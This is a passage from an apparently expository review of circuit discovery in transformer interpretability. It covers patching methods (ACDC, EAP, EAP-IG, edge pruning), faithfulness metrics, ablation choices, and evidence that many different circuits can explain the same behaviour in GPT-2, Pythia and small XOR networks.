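Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces what a head sends to chosen later components and leaves its other effects alone. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. Patching the direct path to the output sharply lowered the logit difference for three heads, which they called name movers. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers computed what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then found the S-inhibition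 heads by looking for earlier heads that affect the name movers' queries, and continued in the same way back towards the input.

### Running a circuit on its own

Automated methods treat the model as a computational graph in which each head or MLP layer is a node. Every node adds its output to the residual stream, so it has an edge to every later node that reads the stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately.

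A circuit is then a choice of edges. To test one, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, run the model on a normal ("clean") input but give each node v this input:

Σ [ i·z_u + (1 − i)·z′_u ], summed over all edges u→v

If the edge from u to v is in the circuit, i is 1 and v receives z_u, u's output in the current run. Otherwise, i is 0 and v receives z′_u, u's output on a "corrupted" input such as the sentence with unrelated names.

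Faithfulness measures how closely the result matches the full model. A common score is the negative Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

F(C) = − average over inputs of Σ p_M(y)·ln( p_M(y) / p_C(y) )

Here p_M(y) and p_C(y) are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. The best possible score is 0. If the model gives "Mary" 80% and "John" 20%, and the circuit gives them 60% and 40%, the score is about −0.09.

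Other studies compare the circuit's performance on the task with the full model's. Hanna and colleagues used (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance and b and b′ are the full model's performance on clean and corrupted inputs. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's and got 87%.

### Three ways to search for edges

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node it removes one incoming edge at a time and measures how much the KL divergence from the full model rises. If the rise is below a threshold τ, the edge stays out; otherwise the algorithm puts it back. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15"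 with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge, which is too slow for large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the effect of corrupting the edge u→v on a loss L as

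(z′_u − z_u) · (gradient of L with respect to v's input)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for every edge, and researchers keep the edges with the largest values. The approximation is crude, and on one task the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the actual patching effects. EAP still recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better overall than ACDC did.

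A gradient describes only very small changes, so EAP can miss a large effect entirely. For example, the second neuron in network A, the XOR network that counts its active inputs, contributes −2·ReLU(s − 1), where s is the sum of the inputs. If the clean input is (0, 0) and the corrupted input is (1, 1), corrupting only the edge into this neuron changes its s from 0 to 2 and the network's output from 0 to −2. But at s = 0 the neuron is off and its gradient is zero, so EAP estimates the effect as 2 × 0 = 0.

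Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs. With five steps, s takes the values 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The gradient is −2 at the first two values and zero at the other three, so the average is −0.8 and the estimate is −1.6, much closer to the true effect. EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence as its loss, which EAP cannot do because the intact model's divergence from itself is at its minimum, where every gradient is zero.

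All these scores treat edges more or less separately. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) instead optimizes all the edges together. The method freezes the model's weights and gives every edge an adjustable mask between 0 and 1, which replaces i in the formula above and blends the clean and corrupted contributions. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty pushes most of them to zero. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. On a version of the indirect-object task with many sentence templates, its circuits had 2.65 times fewer edges than those from the next-best method at the same faithfulness. It also scales to CodeLlama-13B, where a circuit with about 0.04% of the edges matched the full model's performance on a logic task.

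### Sufficient, necessary, complete and minimal

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it produces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. A circuit is necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour. When a model has redundant parts, a circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, so Wang and colleagues added two further criteria.

F(C) is the circuit's average performance, F(M) is the model's, and C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model with a set of parts K ablated. A circuit is complete if F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every K inside the circuit, so that ablating the same parts affects both similarly. It is minimal if, for each part v, there is some set K such that ablating v after K substantially changes the circuit's performance.

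Suppose two heads, a and b, both detect the right answer, and the output is min(1, a + b). Each head has activation 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The table compares a circuit that contains only a with one that contains both.

| Criterion | Circuit {a} | Circuit {a, b} |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Yes: output 1 with b ablated | Yes: output 1 |
| Necessary | No: output still 1 with a ablated | Yes: output 0 with both ablated |
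| Complete | No: ablating a gives 0 in the circuit but 1 in the model | Yes |
| Minimal | Yes | Yes: each head matters once the other is gone |

Testing the two heads one at a time in the full model would suggest that neither matters. EAP also gives both a score of zero, because the output is already saturated. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the circuit it finds depends on the testing order. EAP-IG, with many steps, gives each head half the credit, because its blended inputs weaken both heads at once.

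The result of patching also depends on its direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes noising, which copies corrupted activations into a clean run, from denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run. In the example, noising one head changes nothing, so that head is not necessary, but denoising it restores the output to 1, so it is sufficient.

GPT-2 small has such backups. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They identified eight of these backup name movers, some of which had behaved quite differently before the ablation. They suspected that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

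*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same kind of compensation more widely. After one layer of attention heads is ablated, a later layer often takes over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, and found that the model partly compensates for the loss of many heads in later layers. A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant in the intact model. A large effect can also make a component seem more important than it is, as it did for the cancelling pair of neurons in network A.

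The 26-head circuit only partly passed Wang and colleagues' tests. Each head made some difference, though for a few it was only about 1% of the original logit difference. Ablating random subsets, or whole classes of heads, affected the circuit and the model similarly. But a search for the most damaging subsets found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and these subsets mixed heads from several classes in ways nobody could interpret.

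They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. On faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would have looked better, even though tests with random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes reporting a separate score for necessity, called "kill", which compares the effect of patching the circuit with the effect of patching every candidate component.

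### What zero, mean and resampling ablation ask

The results of all these tests depend on what value replaces the ablated activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.6 on the current prompt, 2.5 on average over a set of prompts, and 2.4 on some other prompt.

| Ablation | New value | Change | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.6 | Does the output depend on this activation at all, including its constant part? |
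| Mean | 2.5 | −0.1 | Does it depend on how this prompt differs from the average? |
| Resampling | 2.4 | −0.2 | Does it depend on how this prompt differs from the other one? |

Zero ablation can break a model for reasons unrelated to the task, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual level of a signal. The mean can also be a value the component never produces, such as a mean of 0 for a head that always writes either +1 or −1. Resampling uses a value the component does produce, but on a different prompt, where other components have different values.

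Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much these choices matter. They listed six decisions behind every ablation test, including the replacement value, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and whether to ablate at every token position. No two of the seven well-known studies they compared had made the same combination. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially, while replacing activations with resampled values instead of means lowered it. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions. The test that best matched that description gave a median score well over 100%, which means that the circuit favored the right name by a larger margin than the full model did.

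The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 83%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 400%, gives about 238%. On the real task, Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

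They concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. With zero ablation, a circuit for the indirect-object task has to include whatever determines that the next word is a name, but with mean ablation it doesn't, because the averages supply that information, as they did for Arora and colleagues' verb circuits. Neither circuit is wrong, because each is for a different task.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that many tests keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, so a circuit can score well by using connections that the search method never identified. To address this problem, the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports six kinds of measurement for each circuit, with several ablation methods, instead of a single faithfulness score.

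### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Cammarata's essay from Goodfire describes a group ablation in Qwen3-32B. The model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. Removing 18 neurons related to the film changes the answer to "Simba", the hero, and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91.

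In November 2026, Yavuz asked in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* how many of the neurons in such a group are needed. Yavuz ran similar experiments on groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, not on Goodfire's neurons. A group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one.

In one experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Yavuz chose 12 neurons, mainly by how much zeroing each one lowered the answer margin (the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one). Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing them together, and zeroing the same 12 lowered the margin nearly as much on ten new questions. These results are convincing by the usual standards.

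But replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical difference of only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. Later layers depend on this constant signal, so removing it does damage, but it carries no detectable information about which city is the right answer. The random-neuron control could not reveal this because it tests only whether these neurons matter more than others, so an ablation that preserves the constant part of the signal was also needed.

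Yavuz's other experiment used two-hop questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, the model has to identify Simba as the main character, then Scar as his father's killer. Yavuz ran the model on the first hop alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), copied the activations of 12 selected neurons at the last token, and patched them into the run on the full question. The answer counts as flipped if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar".

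| Model | Answers flipped by 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips an answer | Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Patching random neurons never flipped an answer. The selected neurons also had much less effect on other two-hop questions, so they are tied to particular content, unlike the neurons for capitals. But part of their effect comes from disruption alone, because patching in activations from an unrelated two-hop question lowered the margin about half as much as patching in the matching first hop.

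Disjoint subsets that each flip the answer, as in the last column, can arise simply because the margin is small, so they don't establish that these models contain two separate mechanisms for the same answer. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group contains three disjoint subsets that each suffice. If the margin is 7.5 and the neurons behave the same way, a flip takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern, with disjoint subsets for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4 but only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this comparison is exploratory.

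The experiment covers only the last token of the prompt and 12 neurons per question, chosen largely because they have strong effects on their own. It therefore cannot rule out other sufficient groups elsewhere in the model. It does show that the size of a published group is a poor indication of how many neurons the effect requires. The Lion King answer flipped with four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama.

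### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Search methods use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the score ranks them correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of circuits with the same number of parts. They computed each circuit's faithfulness as the negative KL divergence on one set of 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, including when the model was wrong. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness agreed with the model less often. For the task about years, they used the share of valid answers instead of agreement.

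They ran four search methods on four language-model tasks, including the indirect-object task. With resampling ablation, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method:

| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP (learned masks) | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

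The last column gives the percentage points of held-out performance lost by trusting the score, and these losses are small. Each test prompt had three sources of replacement activations, so one point corresponds to about three answers in 300, and some of the reversals may be sampling noise. Other ablations led to far larger losses. When Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits for the year task by swapping parts of a published one, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of more than 25 points. Misranking also occurred on InterpBench, a set of networks with known mechanisms.

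Some misranking would occur even with a perfect ablation, because KL divergence and agreement measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 52% and "John" 48%. A circuit that gives them 48% and 52% has a KL divergence of only 0.003, but its top answer differs from the model's. A circuit that gives them 90% and 10% agrees with the model on the top answer, but its divergence is 0.47. The second circuit is not obviously the better account of the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can rank circuits differently.

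They attribute much of the problem to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and ablation replaces those signals with ones that may not fit the current prompt. A circuit can then score well because it is robust to the replacements rather than because it reproduces what the model normally does. To test this, they selected 100 clearly misranked pairs and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

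This is good evidence that the replacement signals affect the ranking. It is weaker evidence that they explain misranking in general, because the researchers tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and a restored signal may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself. It would help to know how often the same search reverses a correct ranking.

Geng and colleagues' measure has the same weakness as the score they used it to evaluate. They measured each circuit's answers on held-out examples with resampling ablation, so a circuit may count as "better" partly because it tolerates resampled signals. They acknowledge that their results show that the score fails to rank circuits by behaviour, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering the model's mechanism.

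A circuit can also reproduce nearly all of a model's correct answers but miss most of its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that, with mean ablation, indirect-object circuits from four methods kept 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct choices but reproduced only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. The hand-found circuit had a normalised faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. An average over mostly correct answers is therefore a poor test of whether a circuit explains the model's errors.

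### Deciding whether two circuits are the same

Researchers also use circuits to compare models, for example to check whether two models solve a task in the same way. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (July 2026), Sheng and Fu showed that the answer can depend on a detail as small as how ties are treated. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. In one comparison, they used an ordinary ("dense") model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero.

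Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important attention heads in each model and computed the overlap, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It was 0.666, about what two lists sharing eight heads would give. But many heads had exactly the same score, and the software had broken ties by choosing the lowest-numbered head. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, so the apparent agreement was mostly an artefact of the numbering. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, close to the random baseline of 0.155.

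Other conclusions were more robust. When the researchers compared models with different training histories, the ranking by circuit size was the same whether they represented each head's queries and keys jointly or separately. They recommend that every circuit study report how it selected and compared circuits, including its rule for ties and its random baseline. High overlap between circuits does not guarantee similar performance. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both overlapped heavily with circuits found by patching, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful.

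### What a passed test licenses

Passing a faithfulness test supports the claim that a circuit reproduces a given measure of the model's behaviour to a stated accuracy, on specific inputs and with everything outside the circuit replaced in a specific way. For the indirect-object circuit, the claim is that 26 heads at particular token positions give GPT-2 small 87% of its average preference for the right name. This applies to sentences from 15 templates, with the other heads held at their averages over sentences with unrelated names. It also assumes that all the MLP layers stay in place. Wang and colleagues did not ablate them in the main experiments, and the model fails at the task when the MLP layers after the first are removed.

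A circuit that is sufficient under these conditions may not be the only one, since circuits with little overlap can pass the same test. Sufficiency also doesn't show that the intact model depends on the circuit. Testing that requires ablating the circuit itself and checking for backups. If the ablation destroys the behaviour, the model needs something in the circuit under that ablation. This still doesn't show that every part is necessary, or that the parts carry information specific to the question, as Yavuz's capital-city neurons illustrate.

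None of these tests checks whether the parts are described correctly. The same 26 heads would score 87% even if every label were wrong, so a claim such as "these heads detect duplicated names" needs separate evidence. Wang and colleagues got some by testing a prediction that if the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating the indirect object as well should make it err more often. When they added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead.

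## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

If two circuits with little in common both reproduce a behaviour, a researcher who finds only one may wrongly report it as the mechanism. In a very small network, researchers can test every circuit to see how often this could happen.

### Every circuit in a small XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched in two ways for explanations of its behaviour.

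The circuit-first search deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections in turn and ran what remained as a standalone network. It found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. It then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A reading divides each neuron's activations into "off" and "on", and it is consistent if these values always determine the next gate's value.

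Network A, the XOR network that counts its active inputs, shows how this test works. Its first neuron has activations 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. The neuron is an OR gate if anything above 0 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The second neuron is an AND gate either way. If both neurons were AND gates, both would be off for (0, 0) and (1, 0), but XOR requires different outputs for these two inputs, so only the OR reading of the first neuron is consistent.

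A larger network has many more possible readings. A neuron's four different activations can be divided in three places, so six such neurons allow 3⁶ = 729 combinations before the consistency test removes any. The 85 perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues started from a combination of logic gates that computes XOR and looked for neurons that carry its intermediate values. They scored each alignment by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which measures how often the network and the algorithm agree after matching internal values are swapped in both. They tried two of the 56 XOR formulas that could fit the network's depth. Both had perfect alignments, 159 in total, not counting any that a broader alignment already covered.

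The researchers then trained networks of different widths on a range of logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds, because they tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network and never assigned one gate to several neurons.

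Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, with a significant decline up to four gates, so spare capacity seems to account for part of the ambiguity. A language model that has to use most of its capacity might be less ambiguous than these networks, but nobody can count all its circuits to check.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and searched its last few layers, which had only three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output of those layers. Joining any of these circuits to the intact earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

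These counts exaggerate the number of real alternatives. Suppose a circuit works and ten of the connections outside it have no effect on the answer. Adding any combination of the ten gives another perfect circuit, which makes 1,024 circuits that differ only in connections that have no effect. Counting only the circuits that would fail if any connection were removed would be more informative. The main claim still holds, though, because two rival explanations are enough to support it, and two different algorithms aligned perfectly with the same network.

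### When two explanations conflict

Many explanations of the same network are compatible. For example, "it returns 1 when the inputs differ" and "one neuron counts the active inputs and another cancels the count" are both true of network A and differ only in their level of detail. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or different locations for the same algorithm.

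The part about locations seems too strict. If we split network A's first neuron into two identical copies, it is true that the first copy carries the count and also true that the second does. These claims conflict only if one of them includes the condition that the count is nowhere else.

Explanations can conflict more seriously when they propose different algorithms. One account of network A is that it counts, and another is that it uses OR and AND gates. Patching supports the counting account, but the gate readings don't distinguish activations of 1 from activations of 2. Some of the ambiguity in the XOR experiments therefore arises because the tests discard information, and finer measurements would remove that part.

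### Two GPT-2 circuits with few edges in common

GPT-2 small has far too many edges to test every circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a second circuit by penalising resemblance to the first. It uses DiscoGP, which gives each edge e an adjustable score l_e, converts the score to a number σ(l_e) between 0 and 1, and sets unselected edges to zero. The paper calls the resulting standalone circuit a sheaf.

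The search rewards circuits that perform the task, have few edges, and leave the remaining edges unable to perform it. To find an alternative to an earlier circuit R, Chen and colleagues added this penalty:

overlap penalty = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the whole model. Any edge that R already contains now carries an extra penalty, so the search keeps it only if it is hard to replace.

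They applied this to the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 should assign a higher probability to "Mary" than to the repeated name "John". Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right name gets the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of all the other edges without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

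The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. On other common tasks, the overlap between pairs was between 5.1% and 11.0%. The 96 shared edges are about twice the 46 or so that two random sets of the same sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. The two circuits also share 64.2% of their nodes, so they mostly connect the same attention heads and MLP layers in different ways. Without the penalty, two circuits found from different seeds shared 18.5% of their edges.

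Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task, all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. The last row of the table is a problem for this conclusion. The edges outside the first circuit include 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, yet when the model runs with every edge outside the first circuit, it does no better than guessing. Either the second circuit cannot work without the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the other 30,000 or so edges disrupt it when the first is missing. In both cases, the second circuit cannot take over the task when the first is removed.

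In 20 runs with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. But adding more circuits can only shrink the set of edges they all share, and 20 random selections of 3% of the edges would almost certainly have none in common. The 11 shared edges look more like evidence for a common core, because the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time when Chen and colleagues ran those edges alone.

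### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues then searched these 11 edges for the smallest circuit that still worked. They found one with three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This circuit scores 86.7% on its own.

They also removed these edges from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The three edges form a single chain, so removing any one breaks it, and the model evidently works without it. The drop in accuracy after removing a second edge must involve other paths that use the same edges.

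Chen and colleagues conclude that no single edge is indispensable, but when they prohibited all three, their search found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% on the whole task. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched for a separate circuit for each order. This success is weak evidence of an alternative mechanism, because splitting the prompts makes the task easier. The right answer is always the first name in one group and the second name in the other, so a circuit could be perfect on its group by always copying the name in that position.

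The three-edge circuit may also solve the task in a way that the intact model doesn't. None of its edges feeds the head's queries or keys, so the head has no information about which token to attend to and should attend to all of them equally. Wang and colleagues classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of any name it attends to. If it also does this in the three-edge circuit, it lowers each name's score in proportion to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary", the right answer, ends up with the higher score. But in the intact model, this head attends mainly to the right name and so lowers that name's score.

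### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose a model has ten edges, each of which adds a whole number from 0 to 10 to the output, and a circuit keeps five of them. There are 252 such circuits but only 51 possible totals, from 0 to 50, so at least two circuits must have the same total. A real model has vastly more possible circuits. Two circuits can also give the same answer when their totals differ slightly, as long as the model scores that answer far enough above the alternatives. If a stronger counting condition holds, some of the matching pairs must also have few edges in common.

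But the totals have to match on every prompt. With two prompts, there are 51² = 2,601 possible pairs of totals, more than the 252 circuits, so two circuits are no longer guaranteed to share the same pair. Each further prompt multiplies the number of possibilities by 51.

Two circuits can have outputs that match each other but differ from the model's. The proof rules this out by assuming that both circuits' outputs stay close to the model's, which is a large part of what has to be proved. It also assumes that each edge's contribution is approximately fixed, although these circuits leave out about 96% of the model's edges, so the remaining components receive very different inputs. The theorem describes one way that low-overlap circuits could arise, so the evidence that they exist in GPT-2 has to come from the experiments.

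### Why a working circuit may not be one the model uses

Choosing which connections to keep can itself create the ability to do a task. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020) took a large image classifier with random weights and optimised only which connections to keep, leaving the weights untrained. The resulting network classified ImageNet photographs as well as a smaller network trained in the usual way. The original random network had no mechanism for recognising photographs until this selection created one from its connections.

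A search over GPT-2's 32,491 edges that is rewarded for giving the right answer could also, to some extent, build a mechanism instead of finding one that was already there. Testing the circuit on new prompts does not rule this out, because a mechanism built by the search can generalise just as well as one the model already had.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34% of their edges. When the circuits were scored only on how strongly they favoured the right name, the least similar pair shared 6.4%. The circuits therefore varied more when the search was less constrained by the model's behaviour.

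Optimised masks cannot be the only reason that searches find different circuits. ACDC removes edges one at a time and trains no mask, but it also found different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it tested the heads in each layer. With resampling ablation, the average circuit had 353 edges, and 174 of them appeared in every run, so about half of a typical ACDC circuit depended on an arbitrary choice of order.

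Even when the model uses all of the circuits, they may be parts of one mechanism. If many heads each add a little to the correct name's lead, several separate groups of heads can each be large enough to produce the answer. The same may be true of Yavuz's disjoint subsets of neurons. In such a model, one mechanism adds up all the contributions, and each circuit shows part of it.

A model may still use a single mechanism for a behaviour even when many circuits are each sufficient to produce it. Finding many such circuits does show that none of them is the only part of the model that can produce the behaviour. To show that two circuits are separate mechanisms, researchers would need evidence that they work differently, for example that they carry different intermediate information or fail on different inputs.

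### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* directly tests whether different circuits do different things. The researchers used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated tokens, and then "A B C", and has to predict D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common each token was in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits in total.

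Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, so the band affected which edges ACDC chose. To test whether band-specific edges mattered more for their own band, the researchers started with the edges shared by all five conditions. They then added the edges found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy on prompts from that condition and from the others.

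| Pythia model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

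The supposedly specialised edges helped the other conditions almost as much as their own. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the fully shared edges lacked. Looking only at the edges common to all conditions can therefore understate how much the circuits have in common. In Pythia-1.4B, those edges kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy.

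The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, as it did when both prompts came from the same band. This experiment is especially informative because it uses the full model and does not depend on ACDC.

One result seems to conflict with this. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common tokens, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare ones. The researchers attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rare tokens had more edges. When they repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, where the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, the difference reversed in four of the five models.

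A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, either copying an answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table, with a token at the start of the prompt indicating which to use. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their edges, while circuits from repeated runs on the same rule shared 79%. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore recognise two mechanisms when they are this distinct, but it might still miss subtler differences in the Pythia models, such as the same edge having different functions at different token positions.

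*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes three reasons why circuits may differ. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may be equally good, or the model may contain independent routes to the answer. The Pythia results directly support the first two explanations. They are compatible with the third but don't establish it, because establishing it would require ablating several circuits together.

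It is also possible to mistake several mechanisms for one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that a model may process different examples of the same task by different mechanisms. When it does, a search that averages over the whole dataset merges those mechanisms into one circuit. The paper proposes grouping examples that seem to use similar mechanisms before searching for circuits. We therefore cannot infer the number of mechanisms from the number of circuits found.

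### A precedent from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have studied a similar problem in real nervous systems. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They ran more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, varying the cell properties and connection strengths. Versions with very different settings produced almost the same rhythm.

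This kind of result shows differences between networks, although researchers sometimes cite it as support for the idea that one network has many mechanisms. Each simulated circuit had one definite set of cells and connections, but the rhythm alone was not enough to identify it. The closest parallel is with networks A and B, which compute XOR in different ways. The result is a good reason not to assume that a circuit found in one model will exist in another with the same behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect several separate mechanisms inside GPT-2.

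### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One view is that understanding a behaviour includes having a unique explanation of it. Méloux and colleagues cite research in psychology and philosophy on people's preference for a single coherent account, and on their sense that they have not fully understood something when explanations conflict. This preference is not evidence that a unique explanation exists. Still, if two accounts of how a network works contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and someone who cannot tell which does not yet understand the network.

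On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over a method that searches for the directions in activation space that carry a given variable. Critics argued that intervening on these directions could activate pathways that are normally dormant, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied in part that the method's explanations still allowed researchers to predict and manipulate the model. Both sides could be right, because they were judging the method by different standards.

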